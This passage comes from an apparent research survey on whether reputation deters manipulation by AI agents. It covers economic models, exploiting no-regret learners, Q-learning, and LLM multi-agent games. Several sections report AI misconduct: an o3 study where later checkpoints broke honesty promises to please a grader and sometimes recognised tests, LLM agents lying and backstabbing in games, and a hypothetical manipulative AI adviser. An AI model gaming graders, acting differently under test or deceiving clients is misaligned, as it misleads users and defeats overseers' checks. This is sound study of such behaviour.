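The last condition is easy to misread, because the good mechanic wants to do the right repair but isn't committed to it. It also cares about future business, so it does the wrong repair when the right one looks too suspicious. A committed mechanic would do the right repair regardless of its reputation. With the payoffs used here, customers who think there is at least a one-in-three chance that the mechanic is committed will hire it whatever the other types do. There is then an equilibrium in which a patient good mechanic earns nearly 1 per period. But when both the committed type and the bad type are rare, the committed type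 has to be vastly more likely than the bad one to have this effect.

Ely and colleagues found that the problem persists when customers also hear whether earlier cars ran properly after the repair, unless this information is perfectly accurate. It won't be if the mechanic sometimes makes an honest misdiagnosis. The problem disappears if customers can see the mechanic's whole rule for choosing repairs, including what it would have done after a different diagnosis.

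A good mechanic could also prove itself by offering a rebate. If the rebate were worth slightly more than 0.5, customers would come even if they expected the same repair for every car. In one equilibrium, the good mechanic gives the rebate once and customers trust it from then on. This works because the bad mechanic in the model never gives rebates. A manipulator that could choose its tactics might well give one too.

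Shorter records do not solve the problem. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory*, studied customers who see only a fixed number of recent periods, and found no record length that works. If the record is long, a bad stretch keeps customers away, and their absence then discourages later customers. If it is short enough to avoid this, it contains too little information to change anyone's decision.

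Long-lived clients can help, even though they weaken the guarantee for honest conduct. Ely and Välimäki showed that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. But Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, found that an expert's concern for its reputation could still be far too strong, even in a lasting relationship. The expert they studied wants a client to keep using its services for as long as possible, whether or not it can produce anything of value.

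### Honest advice that looks like manipulation

An AI insurance adviser could end up in the mechanic's position. Suppose half its clients need an expensive policy that pays its operator a commission, and the other half need a cheap one that does not. A manipulative adviser would recommend the expensive policy to everyone. If later clients can see an adviser's past recommendations but not what each client needed, a run of clients who need the expensive policy will make an honest adviser look manipulative. To protect its reputation, it might recommend the cheap policy to the next client even if that client needs the expensive one, leaving them underinsured. The adviser would then be manipulating the client, by deliberately misleading them, only to avoid looking manipulative.

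This can happen even when an adviser isn't close to losing all its business. Wolitzky describes a result from Morris's model of good and biased advisers, in which an adviser gives advice twice. If the adviser cares much more about the second occasion, the first advice contains no information in the only equilibrium. This is because if honest advice made one recommendation look better than the other, both types would make that recommendation regardless of the facts.

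Concern for reputation can also make advice incomplete rather than wrong. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models an expert who wants the client to do well but also wants to protect a reputation. Advice with precise conditions, such as "buy this if your income is stable and you have no other cover", is more useful, but it makes the expert look more confident, so being wrong does more damage to the expert's reputation. The expert may therefore leave out conditions the client needed to know.

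Honest conduct may also make buyers think worse of what the agent is selling. In Pei's model of interdependent values, buyers care about both a seller's effort and the hidden quality of its product. If they think sellers with poor products are more likely to make an effort, effort becomes a bad sign. Similarly, an adviser that discloses every risk could lead clients to think its products are unusually risky. Pei proved that a patient seller can then earn less than its commitment payoff. But in the paper's main example, effort costs low-quality sellers more than high-quality ones, and the guarantee still holds if buyers initially think high quality is more likely than low.

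Sometimes an expert stays honest because a convincing lie takes too much work. Ely and colleagues imagine a stockbroker who wants to avoid looking like a broker who always says times are good. When times are good, the stockbroker might be tempted to say they are bad. But if assembling persuasive evidence for a false report takes more work than writing an honest one, the bad-reputation result no longer applies. A language model can probably write either report about as easily, so an AI broker would have less of this protection.

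Some evidence from a real market suggests that clients reward the verdict they want. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* studied vehicle emission inspections in California, where consumers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also depended on how often a firm failed cars in general. Unlike the mechanic's customers, who were avoiding a suspected cheat, these customers were rewarding leniency. An inspector who cared only about future business would therefore have had a reason to pass cars that should have failed, just as an AI adviser seeking good ratings has a reason to agree with its clients.

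A marketplace might be able to give an AI adviser's clients the information that the mechanic's customers lacked. It could test the adviser on many invented clients with known needs, and publish how the recommendations changed with those needs. An honest adviser could then recommend the expensive policy ten times in a row without arousing suspicion. This would work only if the adviser treated real clients the same way as invented ones, and a manipulative adviser that could recognize the tests would have a strong incentive to treat them differently.

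## Whether learning algorithms can build and read reputations

The theorems about reputation assume that clients reason about types with Bayes' rule, and that the agent can foresee what it will lose through its conduct. Many algorithms do neither, and instead try actions, record the payoffs and repeat what has worked. Such an algorithm could be the client that reads a record or the agent that builds one, and reading a record turns out to be much easier than building one.

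### Trust without a prior

A learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by taking the single best action throughout. Suppose a client plays the product-choice game for 1,000 periods against an agent that is always honest. The client earns 3 in each period it trusts the agent and 2 in each period it doesn't, so if it distrusts the agent 100 times, its total regret is 100, or 0.1 per period. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret falls toward zero as the game goes on, whatever the other side does.

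One such learner uses exponential weights. It gives each action a weight that grows with the payoffs the action would have brought so far, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that its average regret after *n* periods is at most

2*h* × √(ln *k*/*n*),

where *k* is the number of actions and *h* is the largest possible payoff. In the product-choice game *k* is 2 and *h* is 3. Each period of distrust toward an honest agent adds 1 to the total regret, so the client can distrust it in at most about 5√*n* periods on average. That is 158 of the first 1,000 or 500 of the first 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and against an agent that never varies the algorithm does about twice as well.

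Bayesian clients who start with a 1% probability of the honest type distrust an honest agent at most six times. The learner takes far longer to trust an honest agent, but it can do so without prior beliefs about types, even if its design doesn't allow for the possibility that an agent is honest. The deterrence argument therefore no longer needs its first premise.

A learner can also escape the trap in which nobody buys from an agent and so nobody finds out that it is honest. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that, under mild assumptions, a player can secure nearly its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner, even one that sees only the payoff of the action it took. A learner with such limited feedback has to buy occasionally to find out what buying is worth. A purchasing agent that buys every day has a reason to experiment in this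 way that a one-time client lacks.

However, the learner responds to the payoffs it records. If it records a manipulated purchase as a good one, it will learn to trust a manipulator as firmly as an honest seller.

### How to exploit a learner

Exponential weights and several other popular algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Good treatment therefore continues to influence their choices long after it ends. Suppose a client uses one of these algorithms to decide whether to trust an agent that is honest for 500 periods and then manipulates for 500. Each honest period raises the total payoff from trust by one point relative to distrust, and each manipulation lowers it by one. Trust stays ahead until the very end, so the client trusts the agent through almost 500 manipulations in a row. A Bayesian client would have ruled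 out the honest type immediately after the first manipulation.

The agent averages 2.5 in this way. It could earn nearly as much by publicly committing to be honest at random slightly more than half the time, since clients would still trust it. The Stackelberg payoff of the product-choice game is therefore 2.5 instead of 2 when random commitments are allowed. Deng and colleagues proved that nobody can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff for long against a no-regret learner with only two actions.

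Giving the client a third action changes this. The payoffs below follow their example, but the story of a client and an agent is added. The client can rely on the agent, audit it, or buy only a basic package. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Client relies on agent | Client audits | Client buys basic package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent manipulates | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

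No commitment earns the agent more than 0. If it manipulates more than half the time, the client audits it. If it manipulates less often, the client either relies on it, which earns the agent nothing, or buys the basic package, in which case the agent loses at least as much by being honest as it gains by manipulating.

Now suppose the client picks whichever option has the highest total so far, and the agent is honest for 500 periods. The client relies on it, and the totals reach 50 for relying, −500 for auditing and 0 for the basic package. When the agent then starts to manipulate, relying loses its lead within 50 periods and the client switches to the basic package. Auditing would now be the best choice, but its total is still −450 and would take the rest of the game to return to zero. The agent collects 2 in each of the remaining 450 periods, which averages 0.9 per period over the whole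 game.

The client has zero regret by the ordinary measure, because it ends with a total of 0 and no single option, chosen every time, would have earned more. But it bought the basic package 450 times in a row when auditing would have earned 1 each time. Swap regret counts this loss because it measures how much better another action would have done in just the periods when the learner chose a given action.

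A no-swap-regret learner resists the pattern because, as Hartline explains, it keeps a separate account for each action it takes. When it switches to the basic package, it starts a fresh account in which auditing immediately does better. Deng and colleagues proved that no strategy against such a learner can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proved the converse, that any learner without the no-swap-regret property can be exploited in some game. A method published in 2005 converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

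It can work very slowly, though. Hartline gives an example in which the learner loses very little by making the choice its opponent wants. An adviser might earn a commission of 1 by steering a client to a product that is worse for the client by 0.01. A learner whose average regret is still 0.01 could follow that advice every time. For two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound above permits that much average regret for about 28,000 periods. Learners are therefore worst at resisting manipulation that harms the victim only slightly, however much the manipulator gains.

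### Recent work on exploitation

The best plan for exploiting a learner can be hard to find. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan against a mean-based learner that earns within a certain fixed amount per period of the best plan. This holds even if the exploiter knows the learner's rule and everyone's payoffs. But the result concerns the hardest games and near-optimal plans. A simple plan can still work, as in the audit example, where the agent only had to be honest for a while and then stop.

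Learning algorithms that resist manipulation when used alone may be open to it when several are used together. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers on a marketplace whose owner knows more than any of them and may try to steer their pricing algorithms. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the owner can sometimes gain by changing its strategy over time. The paper gives algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but each round requires computing a Nash equilibrium. It also proves that no efficient algorithms can prevent it in general unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The problem would reduce to the case of one learner if the sellers could share secret random numbers, but rivals may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict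 what they may share.

An agent that sticks to one strategy can also do worse when it has several learners as clients. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player facing two learners earns less than its Stackelberg payoff.

It is less certain whether language models learn in any of these ways. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) describes regret minimization as an unsolved problem for current models and studies training them on regret directly. For a very small model, the standard version of this training can lead to smoothed fictitious play, a rule that favors whichever action would have done best so far. This is the kind of rule exploited in the audit example, so a developer would do better to train on swap regret, which the paper also studies. On the exploiter's side, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025)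 introduced a method for training one language-model agent to steer how another learns in repeated games.

### Why honesty is hard to learn by trial and error

A client's decision whether to trust an agent does not necessarily change how the agent behaves, but the agent's conduct affects how clients treat it later. An agent that learns by trial and error has to connect lost business with something it did earlier.

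Q-learning is a standard method for problems of this kind. The agent keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, with one entry for each action in each situation. An entry estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes explores by picking one at random. It then sees its payoff and its new situation, and updates the entry for the action it took:

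new Q = old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the new situation − old Q).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose clients trust an agent that was honest in its last dealing and distrust one that manipulated. With δ at 0.9, always being honest is worth 20 to an agent with a good record and 18 to one with a bad record, and no other plan does better. Now let a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 start with a good record and all its value estimates at zero. It tries honesty, earns 2, and raises its estimate for honesty to 0.2. It then tries manipulation, earns 3, and raises its estimate for manipulation to 0.3. Manipulation looks better because the agent has never had a bad record, so its estimates don't yet reflect how much one reduces later earnings.

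The next client distrusts it. If the agent manipulates this client too, it earns 1, and manipulation again has the higher entry. That entry then climbs toward 10, the value of earning 1 forever. The entry for honesty changes only when the agent explores by trying it. Honesty toward a distrustful client earns 0 immediately, plus a share of the table's value for a good record, which is still too low because the agent has rarely had one. With a 10% exploration rate, it takes nearly 50 trials of honesty, or roughly 1,000 periods, before honesty overtakes manipulation. The agent then still has to learn not to manipulate clients when they trust it again.

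The problem is worse if the agent cannot tell which situation it is in. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, paired a Q-learner with a partner that followed a variant of tit-for-tat. A cooperative partner turns hostile with probability 1% after the learner cooperates and 5% after it defects. A hostile partner turns cooperative again with probability 5%, but only after the learner cooperates. In one version, cooperating earns 2 from a cooperative partner and −0.5 from a hostile one, while defecting earns 1 from either. Always cooperating would earn about 1.58 on average. Across twelve combinations of learning and exploration rates, the Q-learner earned between 0.88 and 1.05.

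Compte calls this a Q-trap. While the partner is hostile, occasionally trying cooperation only confirms that it does badly. To escape, the learner has to try cooperation enough to win the partner over, then cooperate several more times before the partner turns hostile again. Faster learning and more exploration make escape easier, but they also make the learner quicker to abandon cooperation after a setback.

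Two Q-learners can get stuck in mutual defection. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, none of Compte's simulated pairs with a learning rate of 0.1 escaped mutual defection within 10,000 periods. With a learning rate of 0.5 and 10% exploration, 92% escaped at some point, but the average payoff was still only 1.16. When one player had a slight built-in preference for cooperation, counting it as worth about 4% more than its own estimate, that player's payoff rose to 1.45, although its partner did not change. Too strong a preference is risky, because a partner that learns can then gain by defecting. A mild disposition toward honesty can therefore in itself raise the payoff of an agent that learns as it interacts.

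### Exploration looks like cheating

A Q-learner that has learned that honesty is best will still manipulate clients occasionally, because it keeps exploring. At a 10% exploration rate, it makes its first random choice after about ten periods on average. Half of its random choices are honest, so its first manipulation comes after about 20 periods. Clients who believe that an honest type never slips will then conclude that the agent is strategic, and clients who punish any manipulation permanently will never trust it again.

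Clients could allow for this by assuming that the honest type slips in 5% of its dealings. Gossner's bound on prediction errors would still limit the number who distrust such an agent to about nine on average, compared with 6.6 for a type that never slips. But an agent that deliberately manipulates one client in twenty would look the same. A developer could instead turn exploration off once the agent has learned to be honest, though the agent might then fail to notice changes in its clients' behavior.

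### Ten learners with public labels

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Q-learners could use a working reputation system. Ten learners met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can give up 1 point to give its partner a larger benefit. Each had a public label of 0 or 1, and saw its partner's label before choosing. A central judge assigned the labels by a rule that earlier theory had found especially good at sustaining cooperation. A player got a 1, meaning "good", for cooperating with a good partner or refusing to cooperate with a bad one. The judge made a mistake in one case in a thousand. The learners explored 10% of the time over 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each, and the researchers repeated every setting 20 times.

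The learners mostly ignored the labels and defected. When the benefit was ten times the cost, they reached about 40% of the possible cooperation. When it was five times the cost, they did hardly any better than under a rule that labeled everybody bad. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others who do well, predict about 70% in the same conditions. The reputation system made cooperation stable if the learners reached it, but defecting against everyone was also stable, and their early experience pushed them toward defection.

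The researchers then replaced some learners with fixed agents that always cooperated with good partners and never with bad ones. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, making one agent in ten fixed was not enough to produce reliable cooperation. At two in ten, the learners abruptly began to cooperate reliably and adopted the fixed agents' rule. The same share worked in populations of other sizes. Fixed agents did not have this effect when the labels carried no information.

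These fixed agents resemble the commitment types in reputation theory, but they have to be present to have an effect. In the Fudenberg–Levine theorem, a 1% suspicion that an honest type exists is enough, even if no such agent is present. Q-learners have no such prior and learn only from the agents they meet, so they have to meet enough fixed agents for cooperation to have a higher value than defection in their tables. A marketplace of learning agents might therefore need a sizable minority that are always honest.

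Another approach rewarded each learner partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to up to 75%, but some groups split over what the labels meant, with some members cooperating only with "good" partners and others only with "bad" ones. Combining a moderate reward of this kind with fixed agents making up 5% of the population raised cooperation to at least 90%.

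The task became much harder when the learners also had to assign the labels. They received no reward for judging others accurately, and without help they never learned to cooperate. Even with half the population fixed, the remaining learners cooperated with each other only 30% of the time. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80%, and in about three quarters of cases the learners settled on the simple rule of labeling cooperators good and defectors bad. This version of the task is probably the closest to a real marketplace, since most rating systems depend on unpaid raters.

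### Paying for reputation directly

Later work found more cooperation by changing what the learners are rewarded for. Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, simulated 40,000 players who decide whether to contribute to shared pools. Each player's reputation, on a scale from 1 to 10, counts as part of its payoff, and players contribute more to groups whose central member has a good reputation. The learning algorithm keeps two tables, one to choose actions and the other to evaluate them, which corrects ordinary Q-learning's tendency to overestimate the value of actions.

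Cooperation rose substantially. But the payoff included a reward for having a good reputation, so these players did not have to discover that one leads to better business later. Because the design avoids the delay that makes honesty hard to learn, it provides little evidence about whether an agent would overcome that delay unaided.

Some players also kept a middling reputation by alternating between cooperating and defecting. In one of the study's settings, cooperation adds 2 × (1 − *R*/10) to a reputation of *R*, and defection subtracts 2 × *R*/10, so a player that alternates can keep its reputation between about 4.4 and 5.6 indefinitely. Patient sellers behave similarly in some of the equilibria described earlier, cheating as often as their reputation allows.

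Agents that plan ahead might avoid these traps without any extra reward. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that language models can infer other agents' strategies and respond to them, which should move play toward a Nash equilibrium over time. According to the paper, an agent that compares long-run plans should sustain cooperation, but one that considers only the current period will generally fail to.

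### Commitments that clients infer from a short record

An agent may choose how often to be honest, but its clients can only estimate that rate from the dealings they see. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies clients who see a fixed number of past dealings, treat the frequencies they observe as the true ones, and choose their best response.

In the product-choice game, the ideal commitment is to be honest half the time, because clients are then barely willing to trust the agent. But a client who sees 100 dealings will count fewer than 50 honest ones nearly half the time, and will then distrust the agent. Muthukumar and Sahai proved that in most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, an ideal commitment that involves randomizing is fragile in this way. The agent does better to leave a margin for error, in this case by being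 honest more than half the time.

| Past dealings the client sees | Agent's payoff if honest half the time | Most profitable rate of honesty | Payoff at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 73% | 2.21 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 61% | 2.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.53 | 54% | 2.45 |

With more observations, the agent can approach the ideal payoff of 2.5, as Muthukumar and Sahai proved for a method of constructing safer commitments. They also found that an agent can gain only a little when clients misread its record. As in Pei's work on short memories, a longer record can leave clients worse off. But the clients in this model never doubt that the agent will keep to its chosen rate, so they would be unprepared for a betrayal.

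An agent may not know in advance which commitment works best, and its clients may be slow to respond when its commitment changes. *Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2024) models clients who hear what an agent promises but cannot check it until later, so they respond to a weighted average of its current and past promises. The agent knows what kinds of client it may meet, but not which kind will come next. Hebbar and Langbort's method still lets the agent learn, with total regret that grows in proportion to √(*BT*), where *T* is the number of periods and *B* is the number of past promises the clients remember.

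Average regret is then proportional to √(*B*/*T*), so if clients remember 100 promises instead of one, the agent needs about 100 times as many periods to learn equally well. The method also takes a lot of computation and assumes that clients sometimes choose a slightly worse option, which makes their behavior change smoothly with the agent's reputation. An algorithm can therefore learn to handle delayed trust if its designer plans for it.

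### Good conduct or a good score

Suppose a developer trains an agent to earn high ratings, and it becomes scrupulously honest. It may have learned to be honest or to do whatever raises its rating. Its behavior would be the same in either case as long as the rating rewards honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, describes a way to separate the two in a similar setting. The researchers studied the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the model is trying to do what its developers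 want, both copies should act as they believe the leadership prefers, but if it is trying to score well, both should do what they believe the grader rewards.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

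| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded task completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

More training thus made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought the grader wanted. Tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend on average across 14 sets of tasks. The model's preference between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please graders, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

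The evidence comes mostly from coding tasks and from one series of models without the safety training that a released model would normally get. The invented documents may also have affected the models in other ways. Both sets made the earlier version break its promise less often than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so much. No model in the study had a public reputation, and a customer rating resembles a training grader only if the developer trains on it or the agent treats it as a score to pursue.

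This result both supports and weakens the case for deterrence. An agent that pursues its score responds strongly to incentives, as the argument's last premise requires. The later version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task completed. But the same agent would also have reason to manipulate clients who do not notice, or to flatter clients who rate agreement above accuracy. Højmark and colleagues also argue that such a model's behavior becomes unpredictable where there is no grader, which would include any job where nobody keeps a record.

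More training on the same score might not fix this, because training has nothing to correct in an agent that already predicts what the score rewards. Asking the agent directly may not work either. In some of the researchers' examples, models that saw a conflict between a grader and a user recognized it as a test and sided with the user because they thought the test rewarded that.

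## Experiments with language-model agents that remember one another

A Q-learner learns that a bad record lowers its later rewards only after getting one. A language-model agent can read about the past and reason about the future, so it might anticipate this and stay honest from the start. Several research groups have studied how such agents behave when they meet repeatedly and remember one another.

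### What a test of deterrence needs

To show that reputation deters manipulation, an experiment needs four features:

- The agent can gain by manipulating someone. Otherwise it has no temptation to resist.
- Others can see a record of what it did.
- They can respond to that record, for example by distrusting the agent or refusing to deal with it.
- The same kind of agent also plays without the record. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the record made it honest or it would have been honest anyway.

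Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace had roughly this design, and its merchants kept lying until a message told them to reverse their last change.

### Strangers with public records

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in a setting close to a public marketplace, where each agent meets a new partner every round and can see how that partner treated others. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximize its own points in four games where everyone does well if all cooperate, but each player has an incentive to let the others down. The agents exchanged no messages, so the games test whether a record deters agents from exploiting a partner, but not whether it deters them from misleading one.

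In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so an agent can expect four more on average. An agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately. If later partners punish it by defecting, it loses 1 point in each of those four rounds, so cooperating should earn more points overall.

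The table shows the percentage of the possible benefit from cooperation that the agents achieved, averaged over the four games. A score of 0% means everyone defected, and 100% means everyone cooperated.

| Setting | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|
| A single game | 7% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| New partner every round, with the partner's recent record | 32% |
| New partner every round, with the partner's record and those of its past partners | 23% |
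| A single game with an enforceable contract | 80% |

A public record helped, but at best about half as much as meeting the same partner again. Seeing the records of a partner's past partners did not help, although the margins of error are too wide to conclude that it did harm. In theory it should help, because it shows whether an agent that defected was cheating an honest partner or punishing a cheat.

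The agents also did not weigh future losses as the theory assumes. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 70% and 90%. Raising it made no difference when agents had a fixed partner, and it made public records less effective. An agent that stays honest to protect future business should cooperate more when it expects more rounds.

The agents also did little to reward good records. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Only first-round partners lack a history, so this may just reflect a decline in cooperation over time. But if a good record brings no more cooperation than having no record, agents have less reason to build one.

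*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) reports a much larger effect in groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in words and scored it from −1 to 1. It also updated a description of how others probably saw it, and decided whether to gossip about the partner and whether to stay connected for future dealings.

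The researchers used three scenarios: a prisoner's dilemma, one in which residents could volunteer to use less energy, and an investment game. In the investment game, which comes closest to manipulation, one agent proposes how to divide the proceeds and can break its word once its partner has handed over the money. The table shows how often agents cooperated by the end.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
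|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues described half the agents as selfish and half as altruistic. If all agents played equally often, the 93% rate means the selfish ones cooperated at least 86% of the time. Without reputations or gossip, even the altruistic agents could have cooperated at most 18% of the time.

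This experiment includes a comparison without reputations, but the two conditions differ in several ways. Removing reputations also removed the step in which each agent considered how others saw it. That step may have reminded agents to behave well, whether or not anyone else kept a record. A control group that thought over each encounter without forming reputations could separate the two effects.

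Gossip added only two to four percentage points. About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, possibly because the agents avoid criticizing others or because they had little bad conduct to report.

Several differences could explain why reputation worked so much better here than in *CoopEval*. Tewolde and colleagues told all their agents to pursue their own points and matched them at random. Ren and colleagues' agents could drop a partner that treated them badly, and in the case studies, agents with poor reputations ended up isolated. Real clients can usually leave too, so *CoopEval* may understate the effect of a public record.

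### Announcements that everyone can check

Manipulation often works through false statements, so a test of deterrence should let agents talk. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then took turns announcing what they would do, and each chose its action in private. Afterwards, every agent saw what the others had announced and done, and rated each one's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games.

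One of these was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Ordering the expensive dish adds only $1.20 to a diner's share of the bill, so it is the better choice whatever the others order. But if everyone orders it, each gains a net $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish. A diner can therefore gain by falsely promising to order the cheap dish, if the promise persuades others to order it.

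A broken announcement is not always manipulation, however. When grouped only with agents of the same model, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements in this game, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned $2.99 each on average, almost as much as if everyone had always ordered the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of theirs by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, and they earned $2 each.

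An agent can also change its mind after hearing the others. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses heavily unless somebody gives up a small benefit. GPT-5.2 broke 29% of its announcements in this game, but fewer than 5% of those breaks matched its private plan, compared with nearly all of its breaks in the Diner's Dilemma.

The rate of broken announcements changed over time in four ways. The table gives an example of each, from groups in which all five agents ran on the same model.

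| Pattern | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Fast fall | Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| Slow fall | Claude, fishing in a shared lake | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Rise | GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

The Claude agents' rate of lying fell from 100% to 6% after one round because they stopped promising not to order the expensive dish. They kept ordering it and earning about $2 each, so the fall is not clear evidence of deterrence. Their lies had gained them nothing, since all five had ordered the expensive dish in the first round. The GPT-5.2 agents also gained nothing by lying, and their trust in one another stayed close to the minimum of 1, yet they kept making the same false promise for ten rounds.

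Claude's conduct did improve in the Public Goods game, where each player decides how many of five tokens to put into a pool that benefits everyone. The share of announcements it broke fell from 100% to 8%, and the payoffs imply that its average contribution rose from zero to about two tokens. GPT-5.2 became about as honest in this game, but mostly by announcing truthfully that it would contribute almost nothing.

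Shi and colleagues did not run these games without the record, so the cause of the improvements is unclear. The agents may have wanted to keep the others' trust, or noticed that lying did not work. Rating one another may also have drawn their attention to honesty.

The prompts also gave deterrence little chance to work. The first-round prompts contained no mention of later rounds. In later rounds, each agent had a summary of how much it trusted the others when it planned its move, but not of how much they trusted it. GPT-5.2's persistent lying is therefore only weak evidence that reputation cannot deter such lying.

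### A record of who told the truth

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without a record of honesty. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents built up industry and weapons, and could attack their neighbors to seize their industry. Polluting industry and weapons used up a shared environment, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the environment.

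In each turn, agents could tell their neighbors whether they planned to attack next, and whom. In some runs, each agent also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbor's past announcements had been. Separately, the researchers varied whether the prompt explicitly allowed lying.

| Outcome | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Environment left, no permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Environment left, permission to lie | 46% | 61% |
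| Agents surviving, no permission to lie | 26% | 32% |
| Agents surviving, permission to lie | 40% | 47% |

Remembering whether neighbors had been truthful helped the group. The environment was depleted and everyone lost in 13% of runs without this memory, and in none of the runs with it.

But it left the overall rate of lying about the same. Agents' announcements turned out to be false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. In most of these cases, an agent made a threat it did not carry out or attacked a different neighbor from the one it had named. Some may not have been lies, because an agent could change its plans before the next turn.

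Memory did reduce what Bhandary and colleagues call backstabbing, where an agent says it will not attack and then does. Of the lies in the game, this one most resembles betrayal in a market, because it encourages the victim to lower its guard. The reduction is the most direct sign in any of these experiments that a record can deter a harmful lie. But backstabbing accounted for no more than about 2% of announcements in any condition, so there was little of it to prevent.

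This experiment has all four features of a test of deterrence, although the agents may not have realized that their own records were visible to their neighbors. The researchers describe the summary as covering only an agent's neighbors.

Agents with memory lied and attacked about as often as those without it, so the group's better survival probably had another cause. Perhaps agents that knew whose threats to ignore built fewer weapons and so used up less of the environment. A record can protect the agents that read it even if it does not change how others behave.

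### Whether others act on the record

A record deters manipulation only if other agents treat a manipulator differently, and results from mixed groups in the Diner's Dilemma suggest that they may not. When one Llama agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it earned an average of $0.82 per round, while they earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

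Because the diners split the bill equally, one who orders the cheap dish is always $5 worse off than one who orders the expensive dish. The gaps therefore imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish 31 percentage points more often than the GPT-5.2 agents and 52 points more often than the Claude agents. Llama saw the other agents' orders after every round and could have closed the gap by ordering as they did.

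Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. The evidence is mixed. Llama's order matched what another agent had announced only 52% of the time in groups with GPT-5.2 and 55% in groups with Claude, little better than a coin toss. Llama may have ordered the cheap dish by default, as it did in groups made up only of Llama agents.

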